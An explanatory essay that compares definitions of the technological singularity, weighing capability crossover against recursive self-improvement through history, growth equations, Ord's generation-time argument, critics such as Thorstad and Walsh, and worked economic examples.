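# Defining the AI singularity: passing human ability or runaway self-improvement

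## What people have meant by the singularity

The technological singularity is a proposed turning point in history brought about by technology, in most versions by artificial intelligence (AI). The word has been in use since the 1950s, but writers have never agreed on which event it names. Some mean a *capability crossover*, the point at which machines match and then exceed a stated human standard on a stated set of tasks. Others mean *recursive self-improvement*, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Very rapid growth in machine ability from such a loop is called an *intelligence explosion*. Still others mean a curve of growth, or a limit to what anyone can foresee.

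Discussions of the singularity often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is a future AI system that can reason at a human level in any discipline, not only those its makers trained it for. Superintelligence is an intellect far beyond that of the most capable humans. Many accounts treat AGI as the main trigger of the singularity, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, likewise treats AGI as a milestone that could come before the singularity, not as the singularity itself.

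### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several heads of AI companies announced that the singularity had begun or was close. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference on 19 May with the words "We're at the foothills of the singularity." In an interview a few hours later for Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said that on his interpretation the word "means the era that we're in". This definition leaves unclear what would mark the era's beginning. It also fits oddly with his earlier remark about foothills, which suggests that the singularity is still ahead.

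Hassabis thought AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). By October he expected it within two to three years, down from three to five at the start of the year, as 程 (2026) reported in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google* reports that he expects fast and gradual improvement rather than a particular day on which the world wakes up to a superintelligence, and that he thinks nobody can predict with certainty what follows AGI. In a conversation at Stanford University, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he said people would recognise the foothills of the singularity in hindsight, in ten years' time. He has a test for AGI that somebody could in principle run, but he has proposed none for the singularity. The AGI test would give a model only what humans knew in 1901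 and check whether it reaches the results that Einstein published in 1905.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, went further in a podcast released on 25 July, saying "We're now, like, in the singularity." He gave no definition, saying only that this was the moment he and others used to discuss "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains the singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, but that explanation is the broadcaster's. In the same podcast, Altman described an exponential curve with no single defining moment, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*.

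Altman had been more exact a year earlier. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that "the takeoff has started". Shivam points to a passage where Altman wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he said was not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code with full autonomy. The podcast remark includes neither this link between the singularity and self-improvement nor the caveat about autonomy.

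Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes what seems to be his reason, given shortly afterwards: "AI is already superhuman at many things." On 22 November he wrote that undeniable superintelligence had arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity. According to El Cronista (2026), he was responding to an announcement two days earlier by Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Musk named no model and gave no evidence, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, disputed the claim within hours.

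Musk's posts are about ability, so they are closest to claiming a capability crossover. Such a claim needs a set of tasks and a human standard, and he specifies neither. Machines have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, and "many things" doesn't distinguish what they can do now from what they could do then.

Some executives have not adopted the word "singularity". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that he believed AGI had effectively arrived, which is a smaller claim because AGI is usually placed before the singularity. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the phrase "the AI exponential".

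### From von Neumann to black holes

The first known use of the word in this sense is secondhand. In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. The trend seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam mentions neither thinking machines nor self-improvement in that sentence.

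The idea of self-improving machines has a separate origin. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines and called the result an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge linked superhuman intelligence to the word "singularity", most influentially in a 1993 essay, and Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book associated the word with long-term trends in technical progress and with the year 2045. Each of the three kept part of Ulam's remark and added something new.

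The word already had meanings in mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, for instance by going to infinity. In physics, it is the centre of a black hole, where density and the curvature of space-time become infinite. The event horizon around it is a boundary past which no outside observer can see. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) argues that the technological term comes from the black hole, not from mathematics. That fits Vinge, who used the black hole comparison himself, and Altman, whose 2025 essay placed humanity "past the event horizon". It fits von Neumann less well, because "essential singularity" is a standard term in complex analysis for a point near which a function settles towards no value, finite or infinite.

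The philosopher Anders Sandberg complained that the term's mathematical association led people to think a technological singularity must involve a literal infinity, and so to dismiss the idea as physically impossible.

### Nine meanings in four groups

Sandberg's complaint comes from *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the most useful inventory of the term. It lists nine meanings from the literature, along with some of the people who held them. These meanings fall roughly into four groups.

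| Group | Meanings | Proponents |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold passed | Emergence of superintelligence; a phase transition to new forms of organisation | The Singularity Institute; Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
| A feedback process | Self-improving technology; intelligence explosion | Flake; Good, Yudkowsky |
| A growth curve that blows up | Accelerating change; complexity disaster; infinite progress; and, as a contrary case, the inflexion point | Kurzweil, Smart; Sornette, West; few if any; the Extropian FAQ, Modis |
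| A limit to prediction | Prediction horizon | Vinge |

A capability crossover, in which machines pass the threshold of human ability, requires neither accelerating progress nor machines that help build other machines. In Sandberg's simplest model, human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt, from a starting point a far below X. Machines reach the human level at time t = (X − a)/b and keep improving at the same rate b. People might still experience this as a sudden jump, because they notice differences near their own level far more readily than differences far below it.

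Some definitions treat the singularity as a feedback process, regardless of the level of ability it reaches. In the broad version, each improvement in technology speeds up the next. In Good's version, the improvement is in intelligence, and a smarter system is better at making smarter systems. Neither version specifies how fast the process runs. If one round of improvement adds 10% to a system's ability, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, improvement never stops, but ability levels off at about 21% above where it began. An intelligence explosion requires gains that don't diminish like this from one round to the next.

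Growth curves call for some mathematics. Let X be the stock of knowledge or technology, and let it grow according to

X′(t) = g·X(t)^φ,

where X′ is its rate of growth, g is a positive constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential: X doubles at equal intervals for ever and is finite on every date. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a definite date, a *finite-time singularity*. With φ = 2 each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so that if the first takes ten years the second takes five and the third two and a half, and the whole endless series fits inside twenty years.

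Few people, if any, believe that a real quantity will become infinite. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, treat the infinity as an idealisation that signals an abrupt change of regime near the date in question. That reading answers the objection that the models are unphysical, but the equation then gives only a date for the change and doesn't describe what comes after it. Theodore Modis, among others, has defended a different meaning, in which the singularity is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve. Growth is fastest at that point and then slows towards a ceiling, so someone using the word in this sense would expect a slowdown to follow the singularity.

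The singularity as a limit to prediction is the point at which observers can no longer predict the future, either because change is too fast or because minds greater than theirs are shaping it. Whether that point has arrived depends on who is forecasting and what they are trying to forecast. The date of the next model release may be easy to guess even when nobody can say what work people will do in ten years. Hassabis's comment about the world after AGI belongs in this group, but his phrase "era that we're in" doesn't fit any of the groups.

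Sandberg notes further ambiguities that apply to all nine meanings. A singularity may be local, when one small group's capability takes off, or global, when the whole economy changes. It may happen on the timescale of computers, human lives or history. Writers also disagree on whether the point, the process or the long trend behind it matters most. Hassabis and Altman both speak of a period without sharp boundaries, so the common question of whether "the moment" has come does not quite fit their descriptions.

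### Three schools and three components

The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in 1998 that the meanings center on three ideas. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this into three schools of thought in 2007: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Their usual representatives are Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, respectively.

Yudkowsky argued that the three views conflict, although enthusiasts tend to present them as parts of one story. Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of machines smarter than people. If Good is right, progress should rise above the trend at about that point, because the machines would be doing design work too. If Vinge is right, nobody can forecast past that point. Holding all three views therefore means forecasting from a trend while denying that the trend can be trusted. The strong forms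 of these views conflict, but milder forms are compatible. One might think that progress is accelerating now, that self-improvement could later speed it up further, and that forecasts will get worse as it does.

Eden instead looked for what the accounts share. In Eden's view, every careful account combines three components: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Accounts differ widely on which quantity accelerates, with examples including intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic output, and the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history, which may last a few hours in some scenarios and decades in others. An earlier definition, from the 2013 edited volume, left out superintelligence because it was taken as implied. The superintelligence need not be artificial, since in a separate family of scenarios it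 belongs to humans who have merged with their technology.

The formula helps separate proponents of the singularity from critics. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, since on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier leaps in complexity. Eden's standard makes him a critic. But the formula also excludes the straight-line model, in which machines pass humans without any acceleration. It describes what the best-known authors had in common up to 2016, which doesn't show that a crossover without acceleration would be less important. People whose profession had just lost its work to machines might consider it just as important.

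### One set of facts, several verdicts

An invented case shows how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose that one March a company releases a system that does every task people do at a desk better than the best human professional, and for less than the professional's wage. By law, only humans may design and train AI systems. The company's engineers still produce a new version every eighteen months, each better than the last by about the same amount, and the world economy still grows at 3% a year. Analysts had predicted the release date to within a few months, and their forecasts of later versions, and of how people live and work with them, also prove roughly right.

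If the singularity means AI surpassing the best professionals at desk work, it happened in March, but it has not happened if the tasks also include plumbing and nursing. If it means recursive self-improvement, it has not begun, because no AI system has built another. Definitions based on unusual growth or the limits of forecasting are not met either, since growth curves look normal and forecasters can still see ahead. Eden's formula is not met because there is no acceleration. The singularity would be under way in Hassabis's sense of the "era that we're in", but it would also have been under way in February.

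Suppose the law lapses two years later. The systems take over the design of their successors, and the gap between versions shrinks from eighteen months to nine and then to four, with larger gains each time. Someone who defines the singularity as a crossover would still date it to March, while someone who defines it as self-improvement would date it to the first version the systems designed themselves. Someone who defines it by economic growth would still be waiting, perhaps for years, until the new systems had spread widely enough to change the 3% growth rate.

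## The case for defining it by self-improvement

Most people who define the singularity by self-improvement start from a short passage in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, usually dated to 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and then argues in four steps.

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
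2. An ultraintelligent machine therefore far surpasses every human at designing machines.
3. So it can design a better machine than any human could and, since humans designed it, a better machine than itself.
4. The new machine is in the same position, so the process repeats and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many people who quote him leave out that condition, but Vinge kept it in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good also thought that someone would more likely than not build the machine before 2000.

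Good starts from a very demanding capability crossover, in which a machine far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, and concludes that an intelligence explosion would follow. Anyone who defines the singularity by Good's explosion therefore also expects a crossover and regards it as the cause.

The premise is also stronger than the conclusion needs. The argument depends only on skill at designing machines, so a machine that surpassed people at that alone would be enough. Good (1962) had assumed less in an earlier version. He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a human baby, then of the baby Newton. People would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage, even though the machine might only have matched human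 genius.

### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument so that opponents would have to say which step they reject. In his terms, AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that, unless a *defeater* intervenes, AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. A defeater could be a disaster, a lack of will or a deliberate effort to stop the work.

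The first two premises lead only to a crossover. The third is Good's argument, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold until superintelligence is reached, which would take 49 generations if superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence (Chalmers's illustrative figure) and each generation improves on the last by 10%.

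Chalmers also showed that the argument does not have to treat intelligence as a single quantity. It requires some capacity, such as programming, that improves a system's ability to build systems with more of the same capacity. The abilities people care about must also rise with that capacity, which might not happen, since programming skill could grow rapidly while scientific or social skill lagged behind. This version gives the self-improvement definition an advantage over one based on passing human ability, because people can identify a loop without settling what "human level" means. In principle, the loop could start with a system well below human level.

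Chalmers used "singularity" only for an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism. This definition is narrower than fast change with unpredictable results, and it doesn't require anything to become infinite. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to 26 commentators, describes the singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones. There would be no singularity in this sense if human engineers slowly built superintelligence themselves.

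### Why a loop would change the course of history

A singularity is supposed to be a break in history, and the best reason to prefer this definition is that it gives a cause for the break. Overtaking humans doesn't by itself speed up progress. In Sandberg's straight-line model, machines pass people and keep improving at the same rate. If human engineers still do all the design work after that point, there is no reason to expect the next improvement any sooner. People would find more and more uses for the machines, but history would change gradually.

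Once AI systems do AI research, the pace of progress depends on how capable those systems already are, because better systems mean better or more numerous researchers. This is a reason to expect the trend in AI progress to break when machines become good at AI design.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh, a critic of the singularity, defines it by self-improvement. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) describes it as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon exceeding human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but no runaway growth. Without such growth, he thought, AI might change the economy and society less dramatically than either optimists or pessimists predict. If the singularity were defined as AI passing human ability, Walsh would be predicting one for about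 the middle of the century.

This reasoning is about the pace of machine progress. Machines that stopped improving on the day they passed people could still transform working life.

### The growth equation

The equation for growth curves, X′(t) = g·X(t)^φ, also captures the difference between a bend and a break. With A for the capability of AI systems, k for the constant and p for the strength of the feedback, it becomes

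dA/dt = kA^p

If p is 0, capability does not affect its own growth, and A rises in a straight line. If p is between 0 and 1, growth speeds up but stays slower than exponential. A finite-time singularity occurs only if p is above 1.

To find its date, turn the equation round. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/(kA^p). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/(kA^p) = 1 / [(p − 1) · k · A₀^(p−1)].

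This works only when p is greater than 1. If p is 1 or less, the times add up to infinity, so A never becomes infinite.

If A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year, capability initially grows at a rate of 50% a year for any value of p.

| p | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 122 years | never |
| 1 | 13.8 years | never |
| 1.1 | 10.0 years | 20 years |
| 1.5 | 3.9 years | 4 years |
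| 2 | just under 2 years | 2 years |

The date at which the curve reaches infinity is very sensitive to p when p is close to 1. It is 40 years away at 1.05 and 200 years away at 1.01. At p = 1 the curve never reaches infinity, and at 1.1 it does, but that increase in p brings the thousandfold gain forward by only about four years. If AI can't get much beyond a thousand times its present capability, the two curves differ only modestly over the range it can reach.

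### Ord's result on the time round the loop

A power of A is only one way to describe feedback, and it makes infinity look easier to reach than it is. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that it leaves out a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity on a finite date. The simplest example is

dA/dt = A · log A,

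whose solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t. Starting from 2, A is 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It eventually overtakes every exponential curve, yet it is finite on every date. Growth might take this form if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number rose, in proportion to its logarithm.

After working out for himself that this form was more plausible than a power above 1, Ord discovered that Kurzweil had argued the same in 2003. Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the technological singularity, doubted that there would be a mathematical singularity because he found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

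In smooth equations like these, only a narrow range of cases lies between exponential growth and a finite-time singularity. That changes when the equations include the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the *generation time*. Smooth equations treat this time as zero, but somebody has to design and train a new model, or manufacture a new chip, before it can help with the next one.

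If dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in years, A becomes infinite after one year. If the same rule is instead applied in yearly steps, adding A² to A at the end of each year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then, after five years, about 3.3 million. A grows very fast but stays finite. It would stay finite under a more powerful rule too, because only a finite number of steps fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

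A finite-time singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds before some date, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero, and fast enough. Ord proves that this kind of singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. AI researchers design faster chips and then run on them, so each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into four. If the rounds instead took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, each would still be shorter than the last, but the total time would have no limit, so improvement would stay finite at any date, however large the gain per round. When the times shrink fast enough for their total to be finite, even a small fixed gain per round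 adds up to unlimited improvement within that time.

This shows that Good's argument is missing a premise about speed. Chalmers had distinguished the intelligence explosion, in which each generation is smarter, from a *speed explosion*, in which each generation works faster, and noted that either could happen without the other. By Ord's theorem, smarter generations alone can never produce infinity on a finite date.

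Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system may take seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that organises how a model works through a task. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same.

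Growth can still change dramatically when the generation time has a minimum. Suppose the first round takes two years, each later round takes half as long as the one before until rounds last one month, and every round adds 10% to capability. Capability grows by 10% in the first two years, but less than four years later it is more than tripling every year. Growth is then exponential again, but much steeper, until it approaches some ceiling. Ord considers this kind of path quite plausible.

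The definition should therefore not require growth to reach infinity. Growth rates of 10%, 20% and then 30% a month may look like the approach to a finite-time singularity, but if that pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is finite on every date. Measurements over a limited period cannot show whether a curve will reach infinity without strong assumptions, because that depends on the curve's whole course. Chalmers's definition avoids this problem because it requires only a rapid rise to superintelligence through successive generations.

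### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth would last long enough even for that. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level. He questions the assumption that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

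Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis was thin. He argued that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human enabled Turing to design a computer, while the average human designed "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are right. Chalmers himself claimed only "some plausibility" for his thesis and called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion.

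Walsh makes the same objection using an example in which each generation's gain is half the previous one, so intelligence levels off. Whether it levels off depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually add up to more than any given number, but they take 12,367 rounds to reach 10. Such a process would be useless in practice unless the rounds were extremely short.

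Thorstad's evidence comes from the history of research. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. The remaining fish are just as hard for an AI system to catch as for a human.

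The best answer is that AI could also multiply the number of people fishing, so to speak. Ord sets out the reasoning with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work, and β, which is greater than 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of computer chips, greater efficiency lets more AI researchers run at once, so L grows in proportion to A. Then p is 1 + λ − β, and growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β, even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

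Thorstad's own chip figures fall on that side of the line. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If an eighteenfold rise in research effort was enough to sustain that growth, β is roughly a fifth of λ in Jones's equation. This rough calculation treats labour as the only input, but chip-making also takes capital, and a new plant now costs billions of dollars. Past returns also don't show what will happen as transistors approach the size of atoms.

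The equation does support Thorstad's criticism of another writer, Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposed that design effort is proportional to intelligence and that the difficulty of further progress is inversely proportional to it. That makes p equal to 2, whereas p is always below 2 in Jones's equation. In Bostrom's example, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. He based the falling difficulty on Moore's law, assuming that research effort had stayed roughly constant, but it had risen eighteenfold.

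The reply to Thorstad also has a gap. In this model A measures efficiency, so the explosion is in the amount of AI labour. A million copies of a competent researcher could do a lot of work, but they are not the ever more intelligent machines that Good described. Ord treats the model as a lower bound, because the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### Bottlenecks, limits and scales

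A loop can also be held up by its slowest part, which would limit the size of the break without preventing it. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest cannot, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. That limit rules out progress becoming infinite by a finite date, for much the same reason as Ord's minimum generation time. But running AI research ten times as fast would produce a decade's progress every year, which Ord regards as dangerous even if the shape of the growth curve doesn't change.

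Physical limits are harder to assess. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the maximum, but also none to think that the maximum is far above it. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper bound. That is a good reason to expect some room above the human level, but it doesn't show there is enough for Chalmers's AI++.

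Thorstad's last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. His examples include ratings in chess and Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Chess ratings are a weak example because they are logarithmic. As Ord explains, a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and it is unclear which scale is the natural one. This makes it hard to say whether intelligence is growing exponentially. The choice of scale matters less to whether intelligence becomes infinite, because if a measure of intelligence becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm.

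Another of Walsh's objections, which he considers one of his strongest, is that being able to do a task is different from being able to get better at it. He wrote in 2016 that improvements in speech recognition had not improved the deep learning algorithms behind them, and that human researchers had improved the algorithms instead. That is less true now. Ord lists AI systems that have found better training methods and faster ways to multiply matrices, and that have helped write code for new AI systems, though he calls these minor examples.

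The objection does not apply to Good's argument, because his ultraintelligent machine is by definition better than any human at designing machines. But a system could be better than the best doctors, lawyers and translators and still be poor at designing AI.

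## The case for defining it by the passing of human ability

Whether such a system would amount to a singularity depends partly on how one reads Vinge. In his 1993 essay, which also circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he compares the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth and says its precise cause will be the technological creation of "entities with greater than human intelligence". He expected this event to lead to much faster progress, which would probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities at ever shorter intervals. In this passage, the event is the passing of human ability, and runaway self-improvement is a result of it.

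He based his argument about speed on evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would outpace people as people outpaced other animals.

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network and its users might do so together. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might improve the human brain. His singularity therefore covers more than a capability crossover, in which machines pass human ability. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably the easier route, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind.

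Vinge's dates apply to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, basing this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He named specific years because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "within thirty years" can be postponed indefinitely.

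Vinge, however, used two definitions. When he compares his idea with von Neumann's, he writes that superhumanity is for him "the essence of the Singularity". Later he imagines a future in which nobody can automate hardware design, so hardware stops improving, nothing ever "wakes up", and there is never the "intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". He had little reason to choose between the two definitions, since he expected the post-human era to begin within a month or two of the singularity's arrival, or even a day or two. Anyone who expects years to separate the passing of human ability from the runaway does have to choose, and can quote Vinge in support of either definition.

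### The weak singularity and the cross-over singularity

In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, the economist Ihor Kendiukhov (2020) distinguishes a *weak singularity*, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a *strong singularity*, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. As in Sandberg's straight-line model, a weak singularity does not require growth to accelerate beforehand, and Kendiukhov notes that growth may even be slower than linear.

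Kendiukhov himself preferred the strong version. People can measure machine intelligence and compare it with human intelligence in different ways, so they may disagree about whether a weak singularity has happened. An infinite value would resolve that disagreement because it exceeds any standard someone might propose.

But in Kendiukhov's own model, AI has to pass through the weak singularity to reach the strong one. Human engineers improve AI at a steady exponential rate until it reaches their level. AI then takes over the engineering, and growth becomes hyperbolic. He measures AI by processor performance, doubling every 18 months, and supposes that people start 100 times ahead. The weak singularity then comes after about ten years and the strong one about 2.2 years later. That second interval is the same however far ahead people start, so an error in estimating the human level shifts both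 dates equally. The strong definition is therefore cleaner mathematically but doesn't produce a more reliable date. Kendiukhov cites estimates of the brain's computing power from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, a range that corresponds to some 57 years in his model.

The writer Kevin Kelly used the phrase "cross-over singularity" in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* to describe how Kurzweil arrived at a date, not to propose a definition of his own. By Kelly's account, Kurzweil compared the processing power of neurons with that of transistors and found that computers would pull ahead in about 2040. Kelly thought the idea of a singularity was misleading, because an exponential curve on an ordinary chart seems about to shoot upwards wherever the chart ends. By this reasoning, Benjamin Franklin could have drawn such a chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was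 imminent.

This is a good objection to locating a singularity at the steep part of a curve, but it doesn't apply to the point where machines pass human ability. If a machine's score starts at 1 and doubles every year, and the human standard is 1,000, the machine passes people during the tenth year. Redrawing the chart or extending it by a century doesn't change that date.

Another of Kelly's objections does apply. He thought people inside such a transition could not perceive it, and he told a story about cavemen around a fire, one of whom announces that they are all talking while the others wonder what he means. Nobody had a test for language in advance, but people who write down the tasks and the human standard beforehand can run the comparison while the change is under way.

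### What a crossover offers as a definition

Anyone who wants the best case for defining the singularity as AI passing human ability has to piece it together. Vinge wavers between two views of what is essential to the singularity, Kendiukhov builds his model around runaway self-improvement, and Kelly is a critic.

One practical advantage of this definition is that outsiders can test it by giving people and machines the same tasks and comparing the results, time and cost. Checking for recursive self-improvement takes inside knowledge of how a company builds its models, including how much of the work its engineers still do. A finite-time singularity is even harder to confirm from any record of growth.

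People can also recognize a crossover without a theory of feedback. Good's followers disagree with critics such as Walsh and Thorstad about whether returns to research diminish too quickly for an intelligence explosion. Both sides could still agree, after a fair trial, that a machine diagnoses illnesses better than a panel of experienced doctors.

People would first need to agree on what counts as passing human ability. OpenAI uses this kind of standard when it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR recalled that the commentator Dean Ball had judged Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to be basically AGI, or at least to meet OpenAI's definition. Cotra and others disagreed. People with access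 to the same model could not settle whether it met the definition, because "most" and "outperform" leave so much open. Cotra called such debates unproductive and proposed a clearer milestone.

The most important argument for this definition is that machines passing human ability can change history even if their improvement never accelerates. People tend to choose whichever option is better or cheaper, and steady improvement can reverse that choice within a short time. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a standard job, and a machine can do it equally well at a cost that starts at $200 and falls by 20% a year. After three years the machine still costs slightly more than the translator, at about $102, but after four it costs about $82.

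| Cost per job | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Machine | $200 | $160 | $128 | $102 | $82 | $66 |

A customer who looks only at price hires the translator in year 3 and uses the machine in year 4. The machine improved by 20% that year, as it had in every earlier year, but the translator lost all of this customer's work. She could not have seen this coming from her earlier orders. She could cut her price, but even halving it would keep the work for only about three more years.

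Real customers are less alike. If the most trusting switch as soon as the machine costs the same as a person, and the most cautious wait until it costs 60% less, the change takes about four years instead of happening all at once. So the speed of the switch depends on both how much customers differ and how fast the machine improves.

Vinge thought competition would make the switch almost impossible to prevent. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a strong economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else will have it first. This argument is convincing for armies and for companies whose rivals can undercut them, but weaker where customers want a human being. Chess tournament organisers, for example, forbid players to consult a computer, and the game survives because spectators want to see people play.

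A machine would not need to be far cleverer than people to win most of these choices. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that thinks much faster, from a strong kind that is harder to describe. He doubted that running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. The difference matters a great deal to his vision of a post-human world, but a customer who needs a contract translated by noon would be satisfied with the weak kind.

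### Steady progress and sudden equivalence

Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at Anthropic, makes the best-known short argument that machines can catch up slowly and overtake abruptly. He gave it as a five-minute talk in the summer of 2025 and published it that December. *Horses* describes three cases in which he sees this pattern.

Jones argues that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly. He dates the steam engine to 1700 and says engines then improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years. For the first 120 of those years, he says, horses "didn't notice at all". The United States had 25 million horses in 1920, and he says 90% of the country's horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. If engines were still improving at his rate, they became only 44% better over those two decades.

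He then turns to computer chess, which people began tracking in 1985. By his account, programs gained 50 Elo points a year for the next forty years. (The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings.) In 2000 a human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%. These figures are rough, since at 50 points a year that reversal would take about fifteen years.

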